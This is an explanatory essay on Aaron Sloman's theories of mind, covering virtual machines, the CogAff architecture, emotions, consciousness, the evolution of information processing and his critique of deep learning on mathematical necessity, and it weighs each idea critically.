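# Aaron Sloman on the architecture of minds, deep learning and the singularity

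## What kind of machine does Aaron Sloman think a mind is?

Aaron Sloman (born 1936) is a philosopher and artificial intelligence researcher who has spent more than fifty years asking what it would take to build a mind. His answer, roughly, is that a mind is many information-processing systems running at once and affecting one another, much as the programs in a busy computer do. He also criticizes two popular ideas about AI, based on this view of the mind. The first is that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks by adjusting numerical weights, explains how people and animals understand the world. The second is that a "singularity" is coming, a period in which machines improve themselves so fast that they far surpass human intelligence.

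Sloman took his first degree, in mathematics and physics, at Cape Town in 1956. In *AI and the study of mind*, Sloman (2002) recalls that he went to Oxford for more mathematics, disliked the compulsory fluid dynamics, switched to mathematical logic and then drifted into philosophy. His 1962 doctorate was on Kant's view of mathematical knowledge. He taught at Hull for two years and moved to Sussex in 1964. Around 1969 he met Max Clowes, a computer vision researcher, who kept telling him to drop his way of doing philosophy and learn to program. Sloman resisted at first, saying he had draft papers and a book to finish, but later scrapped them. He spent 1972–73 among the AI groups in Edinburgh, returned to Sussex to help found a teaching programme in cognitive studies, and left for Birmingham in 1991.

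The main thesis of *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (Sloman, 1978) is that philosophers should try to design a mind and judge their theories by whether the designs work. Sloman argued that most of the old philosophical problems are about processes, such as perceiving, inferring, deciding and understanding a sentence, and that philosophers have had little beyond common sense, logic and some physics to describe them with. People are also bad at noticing when they lack an explanation. Saying that someone went to the kitchen because she wanted a drink and believed there was water there sounds complete, but it leaves out how she found that belief among everything she knows, how her thirst took priority over finishing her letter, and how the want and the belief made her walk. A programmer has to fill those gaps or the program won't run, whereas, as Sloman put it, "Books don't behave." He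 proposed asking of any piece of philosophy whether it could help someone "designing a mind, a language, a society or a world", and he predicted that within a few years philosophers ignorant of AI would count as professionally incompetent.

A working program shows that a certain mechanism can produce a certain result, but not that brains use that mechanism. Sloman accepts this, and says that philosophy and much of science have a more general aim than finding the true explanation of human behaviour, which is to explain how things are possible at all. Hofstadter (1980), in *Book Review*, wrote a twelve-page review of the book for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. According to Sloman, both Hofstadter and the philosopher Stephen Stich, who reviewed the book in 1981, criticised the chapter on the aims of science, where Sloman claims that explanations of possibilities belong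 at the core of science even when no observation could falsify them. Sloman wrote his reply to Stich in 2014.

The worry seems fair, because a theory of how something can happen is compatible with any number of cases in which it doesn't.

 

But linguists also compare and improve grammars, which describe the sentences a language allows without predicting what anyone will say next. So Sloman has a respectable precedent for the kind of explanation he wants. He still needs a way to choose between two designs that both work, and a running program alone can't provide one.

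His forecast about professional incompetence failed, in that plenty of philosophers of mind had good careers without writing a program. But people who study cognition still respect him. Wyatt, Petters and Hogg collected essays in his honour in *From Animals to Robots and Back* (2014), and the philosopher Margaret Boden, a former colleague at Sussex, titled her chapter "Aaron Sloman: A bright tile in AI's mosaic".

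### Many machines at once

By "virtual machine", Sloman means a running system described by what it does with information rather than by its physical parts. A chess program is one, and so is the operating system it runs on. Sloman was already stressing in 1978 that quite different computers can run the same program and that one virtual machine can support another. He also stressed that the layers need not form a neat stack, since two processes may each be part of the machinery on which the other runs.

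He combines this with functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to make one wince and want it to stop. Anything with a state in that role has pain, whether it is made of neurons or something else.

In *Virtual machines and consciousness* (2003), Sloman and Chrisley argue for a richer version of functionalism than the one philosophers often have in mind. They reject "atomic state" functionalism, in which the whole system is in exactly one state at a time and a table gives the next step. For example, if a coin arrives in state 12, the system issues a ticket and goes to state 7. This suits a ticket machine. But a person who is hungry, listening to the rain, halfway through a sentence and worried about the rent is in at least four states, which began and will end at different times.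 One could treat every combination of such states as a single state. Twenty subsystems with two settings each have 1,048,576 joint settings, and a table could list them all. But the table might be accurate and still not show that the worry persisted while the sentence progressed, or that the worry slowed the sentence down.

Virtual machine functionalism treats a mind as a set of separate subsystems, each with its own states that change at their own speed. A state's role depends partly on its effects on other subsystems, not only on the whole system's inputs and outputs.

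A chess program that moves real pieces with a robot arm might have one part that stores the position, another that searches possible continuations, and a third that tracks the time and can cut the search short. Suppose the search finds a threat to the queen, which makes the program look deeper along that line, and the arm then moves the queen. The program may also have examined and rejected a rook sacrifice, which would leave no trace on the board. It may even contain a response to a rare opening that no opponent ever plays. The program's designer can find these facts about it, but someone who watched only the moves could miss them forever.

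In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), Sloman points out that nobody can fully report what they experience when looking at swirling rapids, because speech and gesture have too little bandwidth. So a theory that ties every mental state to some behaviour will miss some of what happens in a mind.

Sloman and Chrisley hold that events in virtual machines really do cause physical events, as when the threat to the queen causes the arm to move in the chess example. An old objection is that the arm moved because currents flowed through a motor, and the currents flowed because of the voltages in the chips. If that physical explanation is complete, there seems to be nothing left for the threat to cause. The natural defence is to ask what would have happened otherwise. If the bishop had stood one square over, there would have been no threat and the queen would have stayed where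 it was. If the operating system had stored the same position at another memory address, many voltages would have differed, but the arm would have made the same move. So the move depends on the position, and the particular voltages matter only because they encode it.

I think that is a good answer for software, where people build the links between levels and rely on them daily.

It is less secure for minds, because it assumes that mental states relate to the brain as a chess position relates to a computer's chips, which is the point in dispute. Sloman went further in 1978 and argued that a brain doesn't limit which mental processes are possible any more than a computer limits which algorithms it can run. General-purpose computers can run any algorithm given enough storage and time, but nobody has shown that a brain can be reprogrammed in the same way.

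### The CogAff framework

"Many interacting subsystems" describes a great many things, including a post office. To compare the possibilities, Sloman and his colleagues at Birmingham developed CogAff, a framework named after their Cognition and Affect project. It is a grid for describing architectures, where an architecture is the parts of a mind or program, what each part does, and how the parts interact. The columns are perception, central processing and action, and the rows are three kinds of mechanism. For a person walking through a town, the boxes might hold something like this:

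| | Perception | Central processing | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | A car looms at the edge of vision | Escape wins out over walking on | A jump back to the kerb |
| Deliberative | An alley looks like a way through | Comparing two routes to the station | Following one route turn by turn |
| Self-monitoring | A friend's face looks worried | Noticing that one has been brooding | Keeping one's voice steady on purpose |

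Reactive mechanisms respond to what they sense, inside or outside the system, but cannot represent situations they do not sense. Sloman complains that people underrate these mechanisms, which can have memory and learn. He spent years teaching students how a purely reactive robot gets round an obstacle. Such a system can also settle conflicts, as when a threat triggers both fighting and fleeing and the stronger response suppresses the weaker. Unlike some researchers, Sloman doesn't call this deliberation, because a fully deliberative system has to build descriptions of several possible futures, of varying length and structure, and compare them before acting. He thinks the vast majority of organisms have only reactive mechanisms.

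The third row is metamanagement, a term from Luc Beaudoin's 1994 Birmingham thesis. A system with metamanagement observes some of its own processes and uses what it finds to interrupt, slow down or redirect them. It cannot observe all of them, because each act of observing would then have to be observed too, without end.

An architecture doesn't have to fill every box in the grid. An insect might fill only the reactive row, the oldest in evolutionary terms. H-CogAff, the version Sloman proposes for human beings, fills all nine boxes and adds "alarm" mechanisms, which can rapidly take over the rest of the system. It also has what he calls multi-window perception and action. Someone reading a page, for example, processes marks, letters, words and meaning at the same time, and each level can feed a different part of the architecture. Many diagrams of artificial minds instead have one small box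 for the senses and another for movement.

### Grief as a loss of control

The framework helps explain emotions. Ian Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin applied it to grief in a 1996 paper, *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*. On their account, the many processes in a mind generate far more motives than it can think about, so a filter protects whatever the person is currently doing. Each new motive has a degree of insistence, which is its power to get through the filter. Insistence is different from importance, so the urge to scratch an itch can be more insistent than a more important motive, such as saving for a pension.

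Suppose a man's close friend dies. Years of friendship have left habits, plans and expectations throughout his mental architecture, and these keep generating motives to ring her, save up a joke for her or undo what happened. The motives can't be satisfied, and they are insistent enough to keep getting through the filter. He decides to concentrate on work but can't keep to the decision. Wright and his co-authors call this condition perturbance. It can persist without showing, so he is still grieving even during a busy afternoon when he doesn't think of her, because the motives will return when the filter lets them through.

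A creature without metamanagement therefore cannot grieve in this sense, because it has no control of attention to lose. It might still be frightened or miserable.

The account explains why grief interrupts other thoughts and why willpower does little to stop it. It doesn't explain as well what distinguishes grief from other states that interrupt in the same way. People who are infatuated or craving a cigarette also fail when they try to think about something else, so the difference must lie in what the intruding thoughts are about and where they came from. Other critics will object that the account leaves out the body, including the tight throat and heavy limbs. Sloman replies with an imaginary mathematician who has no body but is anxious when a proof looks flawed and delighted when it works. As evidence he offers a week or two from his student days, which he spent mostly on his back with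 his eyes shut, trying to prove a theorem in set theory. He adds that other people may be different.

Some of these ideas have run as computer programs. The 1978 book describes POPEYE, a vision program that found words in messy dot pictures of overlapping letters by working on several levels of interpretation at once. At Birmingham, Sloman developed the SimAgent toolkit for experiments with architectures, and Wright used it to write MINDER1, a simulated nursemaid with a motive filter, in which perturbance arose from the interaction of the parts. MINDER1 shows that the mechanism is coherent, but it isn't evidence that human grief works that way. To get that evidence, someone would have to compare the model with mourners. In his caption to the 2010 diagram of H-CogAff, Sloman concedes that only parts of it existed as working programs and that the drawing needed far more arrows.

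### Why he would drop the question of consciousness

Sloman thinks "Which of the boxes makes a machine conscious?" is a bad question, and he uses sleepwalkers to show why. A sleepwalker who opens a door and goes downstairs must have seen the handle and the stairs, and anyone who sees things is conscious. But sleepwalkers are asleep, and people who are asleep are unconscious. Each of these claims sounds like common sense, yet together they contradict one another. He concludes that "consciousness" is a jumble of different notions. The word is fine for ordinary conversation and medicine but useless for stating a scientific problem. He thinks technical terms such as "phenomenal consciousness" don't help because their users disagree about those as well.

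He would replace the one question with many about particular architectures, such as what a system can detect about its own processing, whether it keeps that information or uses it once and loses it, and whether it can describe its state in general terms, for instance as being stuck on a hard problem. Almost any program that tests a condition monitors itself in some trivial way. The interesting kind of introspection needs a subsystem that runs alongside the others and makes lasting, fairly abstract records of what they are doing.

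Sloman wants concepts of mind to be tied to architectures, with each architecture determining which states are possible in it. The concept of deadlock in operating systems works this way. Deadlock occurs when two processes each hold something the other is waiting for, so the concept makes sense only for systems in which processes can hold things and wait. On this view, there is a space of possible minds, with many differences between neighbouring designs and no single line separating minds from everything else. A bee, a baby and a robot may each be aware of things in ways that the others cannot be.

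The obvious objection is that this account describes what a system does but not what it is like to be that system. David Chalmers, whose 1996 book *The Conscious Mind* is the best-known statement of the problem, would accept every mechanism in H-CogAff and still ask why any experience accompanies them.

Sloman first replies that he doubts the question has content. Suppose someone builds a system with every human capacity to perceive, remember, want, dislike and reflect, including all the inner dispositions that never show in behaviour. He cannot see what adding "experience" would then change. He compares the question to asking how fast the whole universe is moving to the left when every instrument is moving with it. This will not persuade anyone who thinks they know from their own case what is missing, and he rather assumes that a difference that changes nothing else is no difference.

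In his second reply, Sloman tries to explain the conviction itself. He and Chrisley describe a machine that monitors its own sensory processing and sorts the resulting states into categories it creates. Each category refers to whatever that machine's own classifier responds to, somewhat as "here" refers to wherever the speaker is standing. A machine with a different history could not share those categories. The first machine would therefore have concepts for its own inner states that it could not fully explain to anyone else, and it might well start to talk about qualia, philosophers' term for the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

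A follower of Chalmers can accept that as an account of why people *say* they have qualia and deny that it explains the qualia themselves. But if the mechanism would produce the same conviction with or without the extra ingredient, the conviction is poor evidence for the ingredient. The account also doesn't commit Sloman to saying that qualia are an illusion. Chrisley and Sloman (2016), a paper that is mainly Chrisley's work, examines arguments like Daniel Dennett's, which go from the claim that nothing has the special properties philosophers ascribe to qualia (being private and ineffable, for example) to the conclusion that there are no qualia. The paper observes that hardly anyone defends that step. People might have real inner states and be wrong about what those states are like.

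Sloman turned the idea into a test. A designer has to produce a single robot design, using only features that are useful for something else, such as self-monitoring. After studying philosophy, some robots built to that design should come to believe that qualia are real and mysterious, and others that the whole subject is nonsense, as happens with people. In 2010 he thought no existing design came close to passing.

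## How does he think evolution produced such minds?

In 2011, Sloman began the Meta-Morphogenesis project to investigate how a cloud of dust that existed about five billion years ago eventually gave rise to crows that make tools, squirrels that find their way into bird feeders, and Euclid, who proved that there is no largest prime number. Natural selection explains why useful changes last, but Sloman also wants to know what the changes were, and in particular which new ways of using information appeared and what had to exist before each of them could.

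The name comes from Alan Turing's 1952 paper on morphogenesis, the growth of form in living things. Turing asked how an embryo that starts out nearly uniform gets a pattern, and showed that two chemicals can produce one by reacting and spreading. If u and v are their concentrations, then

∂u/∂t = f(u, v) + Dᵤ∇²u and ∂v/∂t = g(u, v) + Dᵥ∇²v,

where f and g give the effects of the reactions and the other terms give the effects of spreading. In the version biologists usually teach, u promotes its own production and also that of v, while v inhibits u and spreads faster. Wherever u happens to be slightly more concentrated, it makes more of itself. The extra v leaks outwards and holds u down nearby, so the next peak can form only some distance away. The result is regular spots or stripes. Surprisingly, a mixture that would stay uniform under the reactions alone can become patterned when spreading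 is added, although spreading by itself evens things out.

In Turing's model, the rules stay the same while the pattern grows. In a chapter written in 2011 for the centenary volume *Alan Turing: His Work and Impact*, Sloman added that the rules also change over evolutionary time. In *Meta-Morphogenesis*, Sloman (2012) describes changing environments, changing bodies and existing forms of information processing as combining over generations to produce more complex kinds of control. For example, camouflage and bright flowers would have been useless before any animal could see, so the evolution of vision changed what could evolve next, even in plants.

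Biologists already had similar ideas. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's 1995 book on the major transitions in evolution is about changes in how living things store and pass on information. The biologist Michael Levin argues in *Darwin's agential materials* (2023) that his colleagues have not sufficiently explored how the processes between genes and anatomy affect evolution. Sloman adds an interest in what an individual animal can represent in its mind and what it can do with those representations.

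### Construction kits

For Sloman, a construction kit is a set of components and ways of combining them that makes some structures and processes possible and rules out others. Sloman (2017), in *Construction Kits for Biological Evolution*, starts from a fundamental kit, which physics and chemistry supply. Everything else uses derived kits, made from the fundamental kit or from other derived kits. A derived kit can't break the laws of physics, but it can be used to build, in a few steps, something that loose atoms would almost never form by chance.

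A bird's nest shows how long the chain of kits can be. Atoms bond to form amino acids, and cells join about twenty kinds of amino acid into strings that fold into proteins. Some proteins make a beak hard, some make muscles contract, and some let nerve cells send signals. An embryo uses these proteins to build a neck, eyes and a brain. The adult bird then has another kit outside its body, the twigs, leaves and mud it uses to build the nest.

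A bird building a nest has to push a twig in where other twigs will hold it, because the twig will fall off if the bird just presses it against the nest. In *Varieties Of Evolved Forms Of Consciousness, Including Mathematical Consciousness* (2020), Sloman concludes that the bird must have an internal language. By this he means structured information about the nest as it is, the gap in it and the action that would fill the gap, in a form the bird can recombine for new cases. The bird doesn't have to use this language to communicate. He thinks such languages are much older than speech, and that sign languages came in between.

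The internal language is an inference, though. Wasps build elaborate nests, and a fair amount of that work may need only simple rules, with the result of one step triggering the next. An experimenter could test for such a language by damaging a bird's nest in a way that never happens in the wild. A bird with only rules should carry on with its usual next step, while one that also has a description of the gap should have some chance of repairing it.

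Twigs are a concrete kit, while grammars, programming languages, and sets of axioms with rules of inference are abstract kits. A hybrid kit combines the two, as a chess set and the rules of chess do together. A player can physically put a bishop on any square, but the rules allow only some of them. Abstract kits matter most for Sloman's theory of mind because he thinks that brains came to run virtual machines, which are made of things like descriptions, plans and goals.

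The kit framework seems hard to falsify, because whatever evolves, someone can describe a kit that it came from. The framework would make predictions if people could list the parts of a biological kit and work out what it allows, as chemists can often do with atoms and small molecules, but nobody is close to doing that for brains. Sloman seems to accept this, since the summary of his 2012 Oxford talk, *Metamorphogenesis* (2013), calls first for "much better descriptions of what needs to be explained".

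### Helpless young and competent young

His work with Jackie Chappell, a Birmingham biologist who had studied tool-making in crows, is easier to test. Sloman and Chappell (2005), in *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots*, begin with biologists' distinction between precocial and altricial animals. Precocial animals are competent almost at once. Newly hatched chickens look for food and peck it, and deer can run with the herd within hours of birth. Altricial animals, such as humans, hunting mammals and nest-building birds, start out helpless, yet some of them end up far cleverer than the precocial ones, which is odd if evolution can provide animals with knowledge at birth.

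Sloman and Chappell apply the distinction to skills as well as species, since most animals have some of each. Birds that nest on cliffs hatch helpless, but they have to fly successfully on their first attempt. A skill tends to be precocial when the animal has no chance or time to learn it, or would die trying. Young blackcaps migrate alone, a wildebeest calf has to keep up with the herd soon after birth, and a salmon that fails to recognise a predator gets eaten. Learning is more useful when the environment is less predictable. Catching moving prey is less predictable than grazing, which may be why grazers start with many skills and predators have to learn theirs.

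Learning has disadvantages too. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and parents who guard and feed helpless young run more risks and breed less often.

This account predicts that if an animal needs a skill immediately and mistakes are fatal, young raised without any relevant experience will still have it. Biologists can check that one species at a time, as they have with newly hatched salmon.

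Even animals that learn don't learn everything equally well. Sloman and Chappell cite a 1972 study by Michael Domjan and Nancy Wilson, which paired two signals, a taste and a noise, with two consequences, sickness and electric shock. Rats readily linked taste with sickness and noise with shock, but did not learn the other two pairings. A completely general learning mechanism should have learned all four. So genes can shape what an animal is able to learn. But Sloman and Chappell need the stronger claim that genes can supply abstract knowledge about how possible environments differ, and the study doesn't show that.

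The paper's main conjecture is that altricial animals experiment constantly, often for no reward, and store what they find as reusable chunks. A baby who can pick things up and can move a hand to its mouth joins these into one action, which can then become part of a longer one. A twelve-step task with four basic actions to choose from at each step has 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. If the learner already has three useful chunks of four steps each, it can make three choices from a list of seven items (the four actions and the three chunks), which gives only 343 possibilities. A teaching program based on a suggestion by the AI pioneer Oliver Selfridge behaves this way. It gives up on a hard counting problem, but after practice on suitable easier ones it can suddenly solve a whole class of such problems. Someone has to choose the practice problems well, which is a large part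 of the work.

Sloman and Chappell suggest that stored chunks might explain how New Caledonian crows solve new problems. In a 2002 study by Alex Weir, Chappell and Alex Kacelnik, two captive crows were given a hooked wire and a straight one to lift a small bucket of food out of an upright tube. When the male took the hooked wire, the female, Betty, bent the straight one into a hook and pulled the bucket up. She did this again in nine of ten valid trials in which the birds had only straight wire. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild New Caledonian crows bend plant stems when they make tools, so Betty may have been adapting something her species already does rather than inventing the technique.

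An older experiment, by Herbert Birch in 1945, is better evidence for the conjecture. Birch put food out of reach of six young chimpanzees and gave them a stick to rake it in with. Most of them failed. He then let them play freely with sticks for three days, and afterwards all six solved the problem quickly. Playing without a food reward had apparently taught them something they could use later, although the sample was small and this was their second attempt.

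### Competences that grow in layers

In *Natural and Artificial Meta-Configured Altricial Information-Processing Systems* (2007), Chappell and Sloman proposed an architecture that grows itself. Genes largely determine its preconfigured competences, while its meta-configured competences depend on both genes and the results of earlier learning.

Sloman now calls the whole idea the meta-configured genome. Genes active early in life give a young animal motives to explore and ways of doing so. Genes that act later supply a general pattern with gaps, and the information gained by exploring fills them, much as a programmer can write a function whose values are supplied when it runs. The completed pattern then leads to new kinds of exploration, and the process repeats. The motives needn't involve any expected reward. A child may stack cups simply because something in her architecture produces the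 wish to stack cups. Sloman calls this architecture-based motivation.

If this is right, children can acquire abilities that none of their ancestors had, without any change in their genes. Each generation alters the surroundings of the next, so the same late-acting genes receive different information. Sloman gives the example of children who encounter computers at a much younger age than their parents did.

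His favourite example is language. Schools in Nicaragua had tried to teach deaf children to lip-read, and the children had no adequate sign language, so they made one together. Sloman takes this to show that all children create language, and that most of them only seem to learn it because everyone around them has already settled on the same choices. In 2004 Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek asked thirty Nicaraguan signers from three successive age groups to retell a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a street. The oldest signers mostly showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement, as hearing people do when they gesture. The younger ones usually made a separate sign for each, one after the other, and could combine these with other signs.

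So the children added structure absent from what they had seen. That fits the idea of a meta-configured genome, but it also fits any theory in which children tend to break things into parts. To tell the theories apart, someone would have to specify which patterns appear at which ages and what in the genome produces them.

In his 2011 talk *The biological bases of mathematical competences*, Sloman conjectures that children first collect useful generalisations and then go through a "phase transition", when a new system that can generate fresh cases replaces them. English-speaking children who have been saying "went" often start to say "goed", as though they had acquired a rule. This mistake alone doesn't show what kind of mechanism children have. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a simple neural network that went through a similar stage without containing any explicit rule.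 Critics replied that the network did so because its training suddenly switched to a much larger set of verbs.

Sloman calls these ideas "far too schematic" and says someone still has to find the biochemical mechanisms. The parts about animal behaviour have reached biologists. *How to build an information gathering and processing system* (Chappell, Demery and colleagues, 2012), which Sloman co-wrote, discussed the design trade-offs in the journal *Behavioural Processes*. The larger project seems to have attracted few biologists beyond his collaborators, and in 2020 he was still inviting people to join.

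### Why he looks to chemistry

In 2005 Sloman and Chappell left open whether ordinary computers could support a mind that grows in this way. Around the Turing centenary in 2012, Sloman began to suspect that they couldn't. He had noticed a sentence in Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence: "In the nervous system chemical phenomena are at least as important as electrical." In 1952 Turing published his work on chemical patterns. Sloman suspects that Turing was looking for something that digital machines lack, but Turing left no explanation, and Sloman admits that he is guessing.

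Chemistry attracts Sloman because it mixes continuous and discrete change. The parts of a molecule can bend and move closer together by any amount, but a bond either forms or doesn't. In slides on the University of Cambridge website, he compares Lego, which is discrete, with plasticine, which is continuous, and Meccano, which is both. Meccano strips bolt together at fixed holes but can still swing. He thinks reasoning about space needs a similar mixture. For example, we can imagine turning two rings through any angle, but they are either linked or unlinked.

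He cites the neuroscientists Seth Grant, who has written about the complexity of the proteins in synapses, and Patrick Trettenbrein, who questions whether synapses are where memories are stored. Work like theirs suggests that brain cells do more than simple models of neurons allow, but it is far from explaining how people reason about geometry. The best-known proposal about processes inside neurons is Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's theory of quantum effects in microtubules. Sloman doesn't rule it out, but he has never come across a convincing account of how such effects could produce any particular state of consciousness. He more or less says that his own proposal has the same problem, since he knows of nobody who can explain how chemistry in the brain could enable someone to discover a theorem of Euclid's.

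Even if brains do reason with chemicals, a digital computer might be able to do the same by simulating them. Digital computers can simulate continuous chemistry, and Turing used the Manchester computer for some of the calculations in his 1952 paper. Sloman would have to show that the simulation loses something essential or would be hopelessly slow.

The latest dated version of the project appears to be *Unsolved problems linking physics, biology, consciousness, philosophy of mathematics*, the abstract of a talk at Tübingen, which he posted to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics on 31 May 2021. By then his main evidence was newly hatched animals. A chick can deal with objects in space before it could have trained a neural network on the world outside the egg, so Sloman argues that chemical mechanisms in the egg must be enough to produce this ability. He suggests that as the embryo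 grows, virtual machines control the chemistry, and the chemistry builds new mechanisms that run more complex virtual machines. He compares these virtual machines to a Zoom meeting, which continues while the physical machinery running it changes. He discusses the same theme in *Recently hatched ideas about hatching and intelligence*, an undated recorded talk for the Singapore research agency A*STAR from 2020 or later.

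Martin Dowd, another member of the list, replied the next day. He called it an "obvious hypothesis" that spatial ability is part of the chick's neural hardware, which the genome encodes, and added that probably not much was known about it (Dowd, 2021). His suggestion explains the same facts with fewer assumptions. Everyone agrees that chemistry builds the chick's brain, but that doesn't mean the brain then thinks by chemistry. Training could also start inside the egg, where waves of spontaneous activity cross the embryo's retina and may help tune its circuits.

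An experiment could in principle decide between them by blocking the chemical process Sloman has in mind while leaving the chick's neural wiring intact, but he has not yet said which process that would be.

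## Why does he say deep learning cannot explain mathematical and spatial discovery?

Sloman looks for unusual mechanisms in brains because he has wondered since his doctorate how anyone can know that something must be true, when experience only shows what happens to be true. David Hume had allowed for two kinds of knowledge: facts that people learn by observation, such as that dropped cups fall, and truths that follow from what words mean, such as that bachelors are unmarried. In 1781 Immanuel Kant replied that geometry fits neither description. Nobody has to measure triangles to know that the angles of a flat one add up to 180°, but the definition of a triangle doesn't mention 180°. Kant called such truths synthetic, because they don't follow from definitions by logic alone, and he thought they were necessary, meaning they couldn't have been false. In his 1962 thesis, *Knowing and understanding*,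 Sloman set out to show that synthetic necessary truths exist.

Einstein's theory and the 1919 eclipse observations showed that physical space isn't Euclidean, and many philosophers thought this refuted Kant. In *Gaps Between Human and Artificial Mathematics*, Sloman says it shows only that Kant chose some of his examples badly. Mathematicians had already discovered that a shared core of geometry can be extended in several ways, and Kant could have used that as an example instead, because nobody learned it by observing space.

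A logician can still object that the only necessity here is in the step from axioms to theorem, which is just logic. Sloman replies that people made these discoveries more than two thousand years before anyone had the logic needed to derive them, so they must have reasoned in some other way.

### Maps and formulas

In *Interactions Between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, Sloman (1971) tried to say what that other way might be. He distinguished two kinds of representation. A Fregean representation, named after the logician Gottlob Frege, is built by applying functions to arguments. For example, to work out what "the capital of the largest country in South America" refers to, one finds the largest country in South America, Brazil, and then its capital, Brasília. Although the phrase contains the name of a continent, the city it refers to doesn't contain a continent.

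In an analogical representation, the parts and the relations between them correspond to parts and relations in the thing represented. On a map, for example, one dot lies between two others because the town it stands for lies between the other two towns. Sloman's former student Luc Beaudoin lists common misreadings of this idea in *On reasoning with diagrams and other analogical representations* (2026). Analogical representations needn't be continuous or two-dimensional, for instance, and digital computers can use them. Instructions written in the order someone should follow them are also partly analogical.

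One can reason with such a representation by changing it and seeing what else changes. Beaudoin repeats an example Sloman used in 2002, in which Mr Bean is on a beach and wants to swap his underpants for swimming trunks without taking off his trousers. People can tackle this without any axioms about cloth, by imagining the cloth stretching over a foot or sliding down a trouser leg.

In 1971, Sloman criticized John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who had argued in 1969 that logic could be the basis of an intelligent machine. He thought their requirements for intelligence were too narrow. In *Afterthoughts on Analogical Representations* (1975), he still thought the distinction was important, but less so for the problems AI then faced.

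### The argument from necessity

He later turned the same concern against neural networks. The fullest version is in *Can Digital Computers Support Ancient Mathematical Consciousness?* (2018), and it goes roughly like this:

1. A neural network that learns from examples finds regularities in them and estimates probabilities.
2. Necessity and impossibility are not very high and very low probabilities.
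3. Discoveries in geometry, and many things that young children find out about objects, concern what must or cannot happen.
4. So learning of this kind cannot produce those discoveries, or even express them.
5. People do make them, so human brains have some mechanism that these networks lack.

A neural network could measure the angles of a million flat triangles and find that they always add up to about 180°, but this wouldn't rule out an exception that nobody has drawn yet. Mary Pardoe, who taught mathematics to schoolchildren, told Sloman about a proof she had found around 1970. An arrow starts along side AC of a triangle, pointing from A to C. It turns about A until it lies along AB, slides to B, turns the same way until it lies along BC, slides to C, and turns the same way again until it lies along CA. The arrow is now back on the first side but points the other way, so turning through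 the triangle's three angles has rotated it by half a turn, or 180°. The total is the same for any flat triangle, even though the separate angles differ. Her pupils found this proof easier to remember than the usual one with parallel lines.

A mathematician later told Sloman that Bernhard Friedrich Thibaut had published the proof in 1809. The proof has a well-known weakness, which shows up on a globe. Take the triangle made by a quarter of the equator and the two lines of longitude that run from its ends to the North Pole. The arrow again finishes on its first side pointing backwards, but all three corners are right angles, so it has turned through 270°. The proof works only where sliding the arrow along a side doesn't change its direction, and that assumption takes the place of Euclid's axiom about parallels. Sloman says the triangle has to be planar, so his theorem holds. But people can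 feel they have seen why something must be true without noticing what they assumed.

Sloman thinks toddlers make discoveries of the same general kind, which he calls toddler theorems. Suppose a 60 cm string runs through a ring that someone is holding still. Pulling either end will get the string out, but pulling both at once won't. The string is free only when all 60 cm are on one side of the ring, so one side has to get shorter as the other gets longer, and pulling both ends outwards would need both sides to get longer. A system that went by past experience might wrongly predict that pulling both ends would get the string out faster, because two people pulling something usually move it faster than one.

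Sloman gives other examples in *Why (and how) did biological evolution produce mathematicians?* A child who walks round a house the other way meets its features in reverse order, and counting a row of objects from the right gives the same number as counting from the left. Children may first notice these facts by trial and only later see that they couldn't have been otherwise. This knowledge is useful because an animal that can tell a whole group of actions is bound to fail doesn't have to try each one.

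### Why theorem provers don't satisfy him either

Computers have proved theorems in geometry since Herbert Gelernter's program of the late 1950s, which found a proof that Gelernter hadn't known. Sloman accepts that such programs work, but most of them start from axioms like those David Hilbert wrote down in 1899, often together with coordinates, which date from the seventeenth century. Euclid had neither, and his own axioms were discoveries that someone had to make before anyone could derive theorems from them. The ancients also found that a ruler with two marks can divide any angle into three equal parts, which is impossible with Euclid's plain ruler and compasses. A program that can only work out the consequences of Euclid's axioms won't find that method. Sloman was pleased to discover in 2018 that Alan Turing had made a similar distinction in his doctoral thesis, where he said computers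 could have mathematical ingenuity but not intuition.

Sloman has given at least forty people, most of them not mathematicians, a puzzle about a triangle ABC. The corner A moves away from the side BC, along a line that crosses BC between B and C, and they have to say what happens to the angle at A. They all worked out that it shrinks, though many couldn't say why. A program could get the answer from trigonometry, but few of these people can have done it that way.

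He says that, as far as he knows, mathematicians have never thought this example worth noting, but it follows from Proposition 21 of Euclid's first book. The old position of A lies inside the new, taller triangle, and Euclid proves that lines drawn from the ends of a triangle's base to a point inside it meet at a larger angle than the triangle's other two sides do. Euclid's proof supports Sloman's view that ancient geometers could do this without coordinates or modern logic, but it also shows that at least some of these flashes of insight can be broken down into small steps from axioms.

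As an alternative, he imagines a machine with a stretchable membrane in place of the tape in Turing's theoretical computer. The machine could draw on the membrane, deform it and compare the result with what was there before. He suspects that brains may need chemistry to do something like this. But he admits he doesn't know what would let the machine detect that a change was *necessary*, so his proposal has the same gap he finds in neural networks.

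### Does the argument hold?

He is right that necessity isn't a kind of probability. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that at least half of the whole numbers up to any limit above 1 have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This holds for every limit up to 906,150,256 and fails at the next one. Someone who had checked the first 900 million cases would have found no exception, even though the conjecture is false.

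The premise about what networks learn is much weaker. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers "modulo 113", that is, on a clock face with 113 hours. They showed it about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised them, but after much more training it also got the others right. The researchers then took the network apart and found that it was turning each number into angles and combining them with the rule

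cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

So training on examples had produced a general method for addition, which is more than a record of what usually follows what. Sloman could fairly point out that the network had no way to establish that its method must work. But if training can produce a method for adding, it might also produce one for constructing and checking proofs.

Sloman's own theory of mind raises a further problem. He says that networks of nodes with weighted connections cannot even express the idea that something is impossible. But no transistor can express a threat to the queen, and he accepts that a chess program represents one, because the program is a virtual machine that runs on the transistors. A network's weights might likewise support a virtual machine that represents impossibility. He might answer that training would never build one, but that would be a claim about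 training, and people would have to test it by looking at what trained networks do.

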